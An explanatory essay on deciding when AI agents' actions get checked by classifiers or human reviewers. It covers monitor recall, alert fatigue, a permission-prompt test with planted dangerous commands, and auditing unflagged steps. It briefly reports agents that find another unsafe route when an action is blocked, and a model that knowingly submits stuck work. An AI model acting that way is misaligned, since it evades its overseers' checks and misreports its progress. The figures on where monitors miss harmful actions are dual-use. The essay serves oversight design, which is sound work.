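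The coding tool Cursor uses a small model to decide whether to block an agent's actions. The model can open files before deciding, and it is more lenient when the stakes are low. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* reports how often the model blocks actions but not its recall.

The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an older approach, in which OpenAI trained the agent itself to ask the user before actions such as buying something or sending an email.

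| System | What triggers a check | How often it blocks | Published recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Anything except safe tools, allowed commands and edits inside the project | 0.4% of harmless actions | 83% of 52 real overreaching actions |
| Codex Auto-review | Leaving the sandbox | About 1% of reviewed actions | 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions |
| Cursor Auto-review | Actions not covered by an allow-list or sandbox | About 4% of reviewed actions | None |
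| ChatGPT agent | Actions that affect the outside world | Not reported | 91.0% overall; 99.9–100% for payments, permission changes and high-stakes messages |

The recall figures come from different tests, so they don't show which system is best. But the near-perfect results for payments and permission changes suggest that narrow, recognisable categories are easier to catch than overreach in general.

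High recall doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a system blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. The agents often found another unsafe route.

### Combining stakes with uncertainty

A trigger based only on stakes would check every payment, however small the chance of a mistake. Expected loss combines the stakes with the chance of a mistake. The break-even error rate for a harmless check, $c/(rL)$, falls as the avoidable loss $L$ grows, so skipping a check requires more confidence when the stakes are higher.

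For a 1-dollar check that repairs 80 percent of errors, the thresholds are:

| Loss from an error | Check if the chance of error is above | Error-free steps needed to show it is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dollars | 12.5% | About 24 |
| 200 dollars | 0.63% | About 480 |
| 5,000 dollars | 0.025% | About 12,000 |
| 1 million dollars | 0.000125% | About 2.4 million |

The last column uses the rule of thumb that after $n$ independent steps without an error, the error rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence.

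A developer can reasonably use an uncertainty signal to decide whether to check the 10-dollar step. For the million-dollar step, hardly any developer will have enough data to show that the agent's confidence is reliable enough to justify skipping the check. Even if the agent is right 99.9 percent of the time, the expected loss is 1,000 dollars, and the check would avoid 800 of it. The developer doesn't need a precise estimate of the damage either. If the true loss were only 100,000 dollars, the 1-dollar check would still avoid 80 dollars of expected loss.

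A developer can therefore skip checks on harmless actions, always check the most damaging ones, and use expected loss to decide which of the rest to check. As with other confident steps, the check should use information the agent didn't have.

A few actions are best refused without a check. Auto mode never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a similar rule at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, where engineers block commands that delete whole folders and leave less dangerous ones to the classifier.

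## Sending steps to a person without causing alert fatigue

Some flagged steps should go to a person, either because only the user has the missing information or because no automatic check is reliable enough for the stakes. The earlier calculations treated a check's repair rate, $r$, as fixed, but a person's repair rate depends on how many other requests they get and how many of those turn out to matter. An unnecessary flag wastes a few minutes and may make the reviewer more likely to miss the next real problem. This effect is called *alert fatigue*, and most of the evidence on it comes from hospitals and computer security teams.

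### Overload and habituation

Alert fatigue has two possible causes, which call for different remedies. One is *overload*, where people get too much information to pick out the alerts that matter. The remedy is to send fewer uninformative alerts. The other is *habituation*, where people see the same alert so often that they stop reacting to it, even when they have time to read it. In that case, changing the alert's appearance or removing it may help.

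*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, their software showed them about 1.27 million reminders, for example that a patient was due for a vaccine. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept any given one. They were also 10 percent less likely to accept reminders for every five-percentage-point rise in the share that repeated an earlier reminder about the same patient. The number of patients or visits made no detectable difference.

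If adding one reminder per visit makes clinicians 30 percent less likely to accept each reminder, they could accept fewer in total. Clinicians got a median of 3.2 reminders per visit. With 4.2, they would accept 8 percent fewer in total, though the confidence interval allows for anything from a 21 percent fall to an 8 percent rise. The effect of adding a reminder could also be smaller than the study suggests, because it compared different clinicians and didn't vary the number of reminders.

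Ancker and colleagues tested for habituation by tracking acceptance of six new reminders for at least six months. If clinicians were becoming habituated, acceptance should have peaked early and then fallen. This happened only with the flu vaccination reminder, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. The data therefore support overload but are weak evidence against habituation. Six reminders is a small sample, and these clinicians already got more than 4,000 a year, so they may have stopped paying attention to reminders in general before the new ones arrived.

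Doctors describe both mechanisms. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026). Some clicked through familiar alerts automatically, while others found alerts tiring because each took effort to interpret. Doctors found some alerts useful as prompts even when they dismissed them quickly.

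### What a high override rate means

*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020, or 92 percent. This rate alone doesn't show that the doctors were careless. If 8 of every 100 alerts flagged real problems, a perfect reviewer would override the other 92, while a reviewer who overrode 92 at random would catch fewer than one of the eight real problems on average.

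To tell these reviewers apart, someone has to examine the overridden alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined 496 overrides in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers judged 68.2 percent appropriate, even though they sampled only the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. The other 158 overrides exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The practices' software had already been tuned to reduce false alarms, so removing unimportant alerts doesn't guarantee that people will heed the rest.

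The reasons prescribers gave were also unreliable. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient, but the records showed monitoring in only 43 of them. Requiring reviewers to select a reason for approving an agent's action may therefore create a record without making them much more careful.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46 to 96 percent. The share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29 to 100 percent and varied by type of alert. In one intensive care study, inappropriate overrides led to 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100, compared with 2.7 per 100 for appropriate ones. A developer should therefore judge a sample of approvals separately for each kind of action, since an overall approval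 rate could hide one kind that reviewers handle badly.

### False alarms in security centres

Security analysts face a more extreme version of the problem. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security centres. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. The 99 percent in the title is one lead analyst's estimate.

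The analysts interviewed used "false positive" for two things. One is a false alarm, where the tool is wrong. For example, a company sold a product called a "drop table", and every sale set off an alarm because the same words form a database command that attackers use. The other is a *benign trigger*, where the tool detects what it was designed to detect, but there is a legitimate explanation. An alert about an outdated version of Java is a benign trigger if the company has chosen to keep that version. The interviewees attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

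The same distinction applies to agents. Flagging a harmless search because it contains the word "delete" is a false alarm that a better detector could prevent. If the system flags a deletion the user explicitly requested, that is a benign trigger, and the system can avoid it only if it can check what the user authorised.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports 115.6 million network alerts over about four years at an American supercomputing centre with a nine-person security team. In the later part of the study, the centre received about 25,000 alerts a day, and an automatic system handled 45 percent of them. If all nine people had spent eight hours a day on the rest, each alert would have received about 19 seconds of one person's time.

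Of the roughly 14 million alerts in that period, 49 percent were benign triggers, 27 percent came from failed attacks and only 0.01 percent were linked to successful ones. The researchers couldn't explain the remaining 24 percent. There were 11 successful attacks over the four years, and even the most careful reading of the network alerts could not have revealed four of them.

Merging alerts would have helped with one attack, in which an intruder broke into a database server and used it to probe other machines, which produced 1,101 alerts. All but one concerned the same server, and 1,069 were of a single type, so grouping them by server would have produced one case with a striking pattern. Another attack, in which someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, produced only one of 24,921 alerts, so merging wouldn't have helped. Finding it would have required a better ranking, and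 Yang and colleagues suggest giving priority to rare combinations of alerts.

### Permission prompts for coding agents

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of its permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate could be appropriate. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, the company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved.

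The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode's classifier, described earlier, blocked 937, or 89 percent. The published counts imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the classifier and the testers to approve every command would have blocked 89.6 percent of the dangerous ones, hardly more than the classifier alone. The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier missed.

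Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue during the session can explain only part of this, because testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh. They may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from their own work, or the prompts may have contained too little information.

Anthropic had an interest in the study's result because it was preparing to make auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command did damage, which may have made them less careful than real users, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways. The test didn't measure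 how often testers blocked safe commands. These problems are unlikely to explain the entire gap of 75 percentage points, but 13.6 percent is a poor estimate of how well developers protect their own code.

Data from real use suggest the same thing. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

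The 39 percent rejection rate for plans shows that people still exercise judgment when they read a plan, but not that they are good at spotting danger in one. A plan gives the user more to disagree with, and many of the rejections were probably about preferences.

Frequent prompts can also lead people to turn off review altogether. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had allowed actions to run without approval.

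Once a user approves a kind of action, some tools offer to stop asking about it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. So developers have reason to be cautious about treating a run of approvals as evidence that an action is safe.

### Working back from review capacity

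A developer can avoid overloading reviewers by choosing a review threshold that fits the time they have. Suppose a company's agents take 2,000 actions a day that its automatic rules can't settle, and 10 of them are harmful. The reviewers have three hours a day between them, and a careful review takes three minutes, so they can handle 60 cases. The developer reserves six of those for test cases with known answers, which leaves 54 for real actions.

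If merging related flags turns every three flagged actions into two cases, 54 cases cover 81 actions. The threshold should therefore flag the 81 actions with the highest expected loss, or about 4 percent of the total. The table uses invented catch rates to compare this threshold with a lower one that flags 300 actions.

| | 81 actions flagged | 300 actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cases after merging | 54 | 200 |
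| Time per case | 3 minutes | 49 seconds |
| Harmful actions among those flagged | 7 | 9 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 30% |
| Harmful actions stopped | 5.6 | 2.7 |

The lower threshold flags more harmful actions but stops fewer. The developer can choose a threshold without knowing exactly how many harmful actions hurried reviewers catch. If careful reviewers catch 80 percent of the harmful actions they're shown, the lower threshold is better only if hurried reviewers catch at least 62 percent.

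Once reviewers have no spare time, each extra case displaces another. Reviewing the displaced case may have been worth far more than three minutes' wages, so a step can be above the break-even error rate calculated earlier and still not deserve a reviewer's time.

The number of cases also varies from day to day. A threshold that produces 54 cases a day on average would exceed capacity on almost half the days. If cases arrive independently, a threshold that produces 43 on average would exceed it on only about one day in 20. Excess cases should wait, because approving them automatically would remove the check on the busiest days.

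The developer can use the test cases to check whether the assumed catch rate is right. Approving a test case should have no effect, as in the permission-prompt study. Six a day for 20 working days gives 120 results, enough to estimate a catch rate of 80 percent to within about 7 points. The developer can pool several months of results to compare performance early and late in a session, and shorten the sessions if reviewers get worse toward the end. Some of the test cases should be harmless, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by blocking everything.

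### What to show the reviewer

The most common approval prompt shows a command on a single line. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies this as the case where users get the least information. Prompts with too little information contributed to 31 of the 290 file mishaps in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

A useful request explains why the step was flagged and what approving it would do. In the earlier example of an agent cleaning up old branches, the request could state that the command will delete 14 branches from the shared server, colleagues created nine of them, and three have no other copy. It could also quote the instruction the agent is treating as permission for the deletion. The user can then judge the action without working out what the command does.

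Some of the doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed judged an alert's importance by how hard it was to dismiss, so developers should let a request block all other work only when the case is serious. Doctors also gave low priority to alerts sent to a whole team, because everyone could assume someone else would respond. Developers should therefore assign each case to one named reviewer.

Asking the user to approve a plan can replace many smaller requests and lets the user correct a wrong assumption before the agent builds on it. High-stakes actions still need their own approval. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes a web agent designed to work with a person, reports a study of 12 users. Participants wanted to approve actions such as payments and emails, but half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Some wanted the agent to ask more clarifying questions,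 and two preferred to get several questions at once.

### Agents that ask for help

An agent can also decide for itself when it needs a person. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo for robots that take spoken or written instructions. A language model proposes four possible next steps, the system adds the option "not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. The robot keeps only the options above a cutoff:

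$$C(x) = \{\,y : \hat f(x)_y \ge 1-\hat q\,\}$$

Here $\hat f(x)_y$ is the model's probability for option $y$ in situation $x$. The developer sets $\hat q$ using about 400 example situations with known answers, choosing the cutoff so that the right option passes in the desired share of them, such as 85 percent. If exactly one option passes in a new situation, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person for help.

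Suppose the cutoff is 0.2 and someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.40, both are above the cutoff, so the robot asks which one to use. If it gives them 0.90 and 0.05, the robot uses the plastic bowl without asking. For tasks with several steps, the developer sets the cutoff using the lowest probability that the right option received at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

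Ren and colleagues prove that the robot will succeed at least as often as the developer specifies, and report that it needed 10 to 24 percent less help than with other methods. The proof assumes that new situations resemble the examples and that the person always answers correctly. If the robot asks in 40 percent of situations and a tired person gets 10 percent of those wrong, the success rate could fall up to 4 percentage points below the guarantee. The robot can also be so confident in a wrong option that no other option passes, and then it doesn't ask for help.

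*Magentic-UI* reports larger gains from few requests. On 162 general-assistant tasks, the agent succeeded 30.3 percent of the time alone and 51.9 percent with a simulated user that had extra information about each task. It asked that user for help in 10 percent of tasks, an average of 1.1 times in each of them. With a simulated user that had no extra information but ran on a more capable model, it succeeded 42.6 percent of the time and asked for help in 4.3 percent of tasks.

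Those requests can't account for the whole 21.6-point gain. The agent got help in 10 percent of tasks, which would have added at most 10 points even if every request had turned a failure into a success. The simulated user also gave feedback on the agent's plans and supplied the final answer in 18 percent of tasks, so the agent relied on the user more than the number of requests during the work suggests.

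Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents ask the right questions. They removed or obscured several pieces of information in each of 300 database and software tasks (3.8 on average). The agent could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about these gaps. The table shows the database results, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The last column is a rough estimate based on the other figures, assuming one relevant question per resolved gap.

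| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions that were relevant | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | About 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | About 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | About 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | About 4 |

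Asking more questions helped only when they were the right ones. Gemini asked roughly two more questions per task than Claude but solved slightly fewer tasks, so it would have taken more of a real person's time for less benefit. On the software tasks, no model solved more than 9.4 percent when it had to ask. The benchmark deliberately fails any agent that leaves a gap unresolved, and newer models may ask better questions.

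The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing, which is another example of confidently wrong steps. Claude often detected it but didn't act on it. In 45 percent of what the researchers classed as alignment failures, Claude detected that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

The benchmark also shows the limits of asking only at the planning stage. When Claude could read a database task but couldn't explore the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61 to 11 percent. Most gaps became visible only after work began, so an agent with an approved plan still needs a way to ask questions later.

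Training can improve an agent's judgment about when to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a bonus for the share of gaps it found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, although each test used only 30 tasks. Ignoring the bonus, these rewards make a question worth asking if it has more than a 25 percent chance of being relevant. A developer whose reviewers have less time could raise the penalty to 0.3, which would raise that threshold to 50 percent.

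## Running a fair trial and auditing what was not flagged

A checking scheme can predict failures accurately and still make an agent worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict during a run whether the run would fail. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.94. When the critic put the chance of failure above 60 percent, the system either undid the agent's last action and had it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. On HotpotQA, an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64.0 percent of questions correctly without the critic and at most 38.5 percent with it. The largest gain in the full tests was 2.8 points, for Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, where the agent failed 94 percent of the time without the critic.

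One question was which star of the series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The Qwen agent had the right answer immediately, but the critic flagged it and the agent began to search. The critic then flagged the search, and the agent eventually ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax, the share of runs that ended without an answer rose from 3 to 46 percent.

The AUROC may also overstate how well the critic judges individual steps. Every step was labelled with its run's final result, and the test steps came from only 21 tasks, so a critic could score well by recognising hard tasks.

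### A pilot before deployment

A developer can estimate the effect of checks by running the agent on the same tasks with and without them. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that fail without checks, $r$ the share of those failures that become successes with checks, and $d$ the share of successes that become failures. Recoveries add $p\,r$ to the success rate and disruptions subtract $(1-p)\,d$, so

$$\Delta_{\text{success}} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

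Setting the change to zero gives the same break-even rate as for a free check on a single step:

$$p^* = \frac{d}{r+d}$$

Vasudev and colleagues ran a pilot with Qwen3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks. The agent failed 89 percent of the time, and checks recovered 12 percent of failures and disrupted 56 percent of successes. Checks would therefore break even at a failure rate of 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82 percent. The agent's failure rate was higher than that, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or 4.5 points. In the full test on 202 tasks, the four versions of the scheme gained 1.1 to 2.8 points, so the pilot estimate was in the right direction but too large.

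The estimates rest on few runs. The published percentages are consistent with three runs of each task, or 150 in total, with 16 recoveries among 134 failures and 9 disruptions among 16 successes. With 16 successes, the 95 percent interval for the disruption rate is about 33 to 77 percent. That uncertainty alone gives a break-even rate anywhere from 74 to 87 percent. If checks had no effect, a split at least as favourable as 16 recoveries to 9 disruptions would still occur about 11 percent of the time.

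Some runs would also have changed if they had been repeated without any check. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. An agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between identical runs. In one pair of runs, the reasoning was the same for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One agent then put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the other succeeded.

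A check with no effect produces as many recoveries as disruptions on average, so the break-even rate $d/(r+d)$ equals the failure rate. A break-even rate just below the failure rate is therefore weak evidence that the check helps. To measure how many outcomes change without any check, a developer can run the agent twice with checks off and count the tasks whose outcomes differ.

A 50-task pilot is mainly useful for rejecting harmful schemes. If each task is run once with the scheme and once without, and a fifth of the tasks change result, the 95 percent interval for the change in success rate is about ±12 points. This is narrow enough to detect a 26-point drop but not a 3-point gain. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take about 850 tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, on their 500-task benchmark, reliably detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine full runs with the change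 and nine without, and a 1-point gain takes 36 of each.

### Comparisons at equal cost

Even a real gain over no checks doesn't show that the trigger chose the right steps. The extra computation might have helped anywhere, or might have helped more if spent differently. A fair trial therefore compares several ways of spending the same total budget:

| Alternative | What the scheme shows by beating it |
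|---|---|
| No checks, with the budget spent on a better model or more steps | Checks are a good use of the money |
| The same number of checks at random steps | The trigger chooses better than chance |
| Checks at fixed phases, such as every fifth step or before submission | The trigger improves on a simple schedule |
| A check on every step, using a cheaper check to match the cost | Selecting steps is better than covering all of them |
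| Several whole runs, with a selector choosing one | Acting during a run is better than starting again |

Vasudev and colleagues compared the critic's rollbacks with rollbacks at random steps, made at the same rate. The Qwen agent scored 57 percent on HotpotQA without checks and 49 percent with random rollbacks. With the critic's rollbacks, it scored 51 percent in this comparison and 55 percent in the main test. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points, so it gives little evidence that the critic chose steps better than chance.

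Selection clearly mattered in another paper. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (2026) tests agents that have stored an intention and must decide when to query outside information. On one benchmark, a selective policy scored 0.82, the same as running every relevant query, with 41.9 percent fewer queries. Random queries under the same budget limit scored 0.735.

*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared learned triggers with a fixed schedule. A small model operated the computer. A larger model took over when one classifier detected that the agent was stuck, and checked the agent's progress when another detected a milestone. The fixed schedule called the larger model every three, five or seven steps, and the researchers reported the best of these intervals.

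| Benchmark | Learned triggers | Best fixed interval | Larger model at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 58.2%, 5 cents per task | 55.1%, 7 cents | 60.1%, 13 cents |
| WebArena (web tasks) | 58.8%, 21 cents | 52.5%, 24 cents | 60.1%, 34 cents |

The learned triggers were more accurate and cheaper than the fixed schedule on both benchmarks, although the 3-point difference on OSWorld could be due to chance. They also cost less than using the larger model throughout, but were 1 to 2 points less accurate.

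The same study shows why a trial should include other models. On OSWorld, a small model paired with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.4 percent at 22 cents per task, while Claude alone scored 58.1 percent at 88 cents. Kimi K2.5 alone scored higher than either and cost less, with 60.1 percent at 13 cents, so comparing the pair only with Claude would make it look like a better trade than it is.

A simple rule can also capture most of the available benefit. *RippleCP* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) measured how much saving a coding agent's state helps it recover from a later crash. The first save point cut recovery time by an average of 100 seconds, while a second one, a step later, made no measurable difference. An elaborate rule for placing save points could hardly have beaten saving at the first opportunity. The 12 tasks took only three or four steps each, so the result may not hold for longer runs,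 but it shows why a trial needs a simple fixed rule for comparison.

Retrying the whole run may be the hardest alternative to beat. Vasudev and colleagues calculated the scores that perfect knowledge would allow on HotpotQA. Rolling back only in runs that would otherwise fail would raise the Qwen agent's score from 57.0 to 64.7 percent, while always choosing the better of two complete runs would raise it to 68.0 percent. For MiniMax, the figures were 68 and 75 percent. A real selector will do worse, so the trial has to use one the developer could deploy. A second run also doubles the cost.

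### Costs that comparisons leave out

The budget should count everything the scheme uses, including the trigger at every step, samples the agent never acts on, work repeated after a rollback, and the text that each call rereads. If a verifier reads a 40,000-token transcript at 30 steps and writes 10 tokens each time, it produces 300 tokens but reads 1.2 million.

In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026), the fair comparison depends on which tokens are counted. The paper's system checks each step of a solution to a science question and either accepts the answer or declines to give one. It wrote an average of 44,761 tokens per question and read 71,628, while an ordinary answer took 5,284 tokens written and 795 read. The fair comparison is a vote among 8 ordinary answers if only written tokens count, or among 19 if tokens read count too.

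The step checks had no clear advantage even over voting among eight answers. When each method answered about 35 percent of questions, the checked answers were right 87.6 percent of the time and the voted answers 82.9 percent. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +18.5 percentage points.

Leaving out the verifier's own computation can reverse the result of a comparison. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compares plain voting with a verifier that writes 32 assessments of each solution. The verifier looks more efficient if one counts only the solutions, but with the assessments included, it needed 8 times as much computation to match voting and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8 percent.

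A trial should measure delay separately from computation, because a scheme can use little computation and still keep a user waiting. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) reports the two separately for this reason. The trial should also count human time, including time spent on false alarms.

### Setting the threshold on separate runs

Vasudev and colleagues tested the Qwen agent at six thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9, and it succeeded on 51, 43, 51, 54, 52 and 48 percent of tasks, respectively. Much of this variation is probably noise, so the best threshold would need a separate test on new tasks. Even at that threshold, the agent's 54 percent success rate was below the 57 percent it achieved without checks.

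One way to choose a threshold is to limit the share of successful runs that it flags at least once. The limit has to cover whole runs because small error rates per step add up. A trigger that wrongly flags 1 percent of sound steps, independently, will flag 39 percent of successful 50-step runs at least once.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, give a procedure with a statistical guarantee:

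1. Run the agent without acting on any flags, and keep the successful runs.
2. For each one, record the highest alarm score at any step.
3. Sort these scores and choose a threshold high enough that the true share of successful runs above it is very probably within the limit.

For a 10 percent limit with 95 percent confidence, the procedure needs at least 29 successful runs. An agent that succeeds a tenth of the time would need about 290 runs to get that many. With 100 successful runs, the procedure sets a threshold that only four exceed. The simpler rule in Value of Steering, described earlier, would set one that ten exceed, which leaves no margin for chance variation.

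A check can only disrupt a run in which it occurs, so the limit also caps the disruption rate. An agent with a 64 percent success rate and a 10 percent limit would lose at most 6.4 percentage points to disruptions.

Calibrated scores don't provide this protection, because a score can match the average success rate and still dip at some point in many successful runs. On HotpotQA with a 40 percent limit, using the verifier's own probability as the threshold flagged 60 percent of successful runs. Sadhuka and colleagues instead compare how likely the scores so far would be in a failing run and in a successful one:

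$$M_t = \frac{P(\text{scores up to step } t \mid \text{failure})}{P(\text{scores up to step } t \mid \text{success})}$$

With their procedure, this ratio flagged 31 percent of successful runs and 78 percent of failing ones. When applied to the verifier's latest score alone, the same procedure flagged 12 percent of successful runs and 36 percent of failing ones, so using the whole history made fuller use of the limit.

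The guarantee depends on new runs resembling the ones used to set the threshold. Like a trained gate, the threshold therefore needs refitting after any change to the model, prompt, tools, verifier or kind of task. Vasudev and colleagues recalibrated their critic separately for each agent by dividing its log-odds of failure by a fitted number, which was 1.05 for MiniMax and 8.81 for GLM-4.7. A raw failure estimate of 95 percent becomes 94 percent for MiniMax and 58 percent for GLM-4.7, so the same raw estimate could trigger a check for one agent and not the other.

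### Errors among the unflagged steps

Suppose a trigger flags 500 of an agent's 10,500 steps in its first month, and reviewers find 60 errors among them. If nobody examines the other 10,000 steps, all the known errors are flagged ones, so the trigger appears to have 100 percent recall. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. It arises when only patients who test positive get the definitive examination. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54 percent of 112 studies.

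Precision doesn't have this problem, because the reviewers know that 60 of 500 flags were right, or 12 percent. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that this kind of figure stays unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets examined.

To estimate recall, the developer needs to audit a random sample of unflagged steps. Suppose auditors examine 300 and find 3 errors. That 1 percent rate implies about 100 errors among all 10,000 unflagged steps. With the 60 errors caught among flagged steps, the estimated recall is 60/160, or about 38 percent.

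Begg and Greenes published the general correction in 1983. It applies the error rate among the examined cases in each group to the whole group:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{N_f\,e_f}{N_f\,e_f + N_u\,e_u}$$

Here $N_f$ and $N_u$ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged steps, and $e_f$ and $e_u$ are the error rates found in each. The formula also works if reviewers examine only some of the flagged steps, as long as they choose them at random.

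The result is uncertain because the audit found only 3 errors in 300 steps. The 95 percent interval for that error rate is about 0.2 to 2.9 percent, which implies 21 to 290 missed errors and a recall of 17 to 74 percent. Auditing 3,000 steps and finding 30 errors would narrow the range for recall to about 30 to 47 percent.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show how much one case can change corrected recall. In their invented study of 500 patients, doctors biopsy 40 of the 400 people with normal scans. Corrected recall is 77 percent if they find two cancers among those 40, 87 percent if they find one, and 100 percent if they find none. They also describe a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100 percent, which a single missed case would have lowered to 70 percent.

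An audit that finds no errors therefore needs an upper limit on the error rate. By the rule of three used earlier, finding no errors in 300 steps shows with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 3/300, or 1 percent. The 10,000 steps could still contain 100 missed errors, so the audit shows only that recall is at least 38 percent. Showing that recall is at least 90 percent would require auditing about 3,500 of the 10,000 steps and finding no errors.

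Auditors can use their time better by sampling risky steps more heavily. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 unflagged steps change something outside the agent's own folder. If auditors examine 200 of those and 100 of the other 9,000, each error they find in the risky group counts as 5 in the estimated total, and each error in the other group counts as 90. The auditors must still choose steps at random within each group. They can't add steps found through complaints to the sample, because those are much more likely to contain errors.

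Auditors miss errors too. If they detect all the errors in flagged steps but only half of those in unflagged ones, the true number missed is about 200 and recall is 23 percent. Mixing flagged and unflagged steps without labels makes auditors less likely to check the unflagged ones carelessly, and test cases like those used for reviewers can show how many errors auditors miss.

Auditing steps doesn't reveal disruptions, because once a check has replaced an action, nobody can see how the run would have ended without the check. To keep measuring disruptions, the developer can turn checks off in a small random share of low-stakes runs and compare their success rate with that of the low-stakes runs where checks stayed on.
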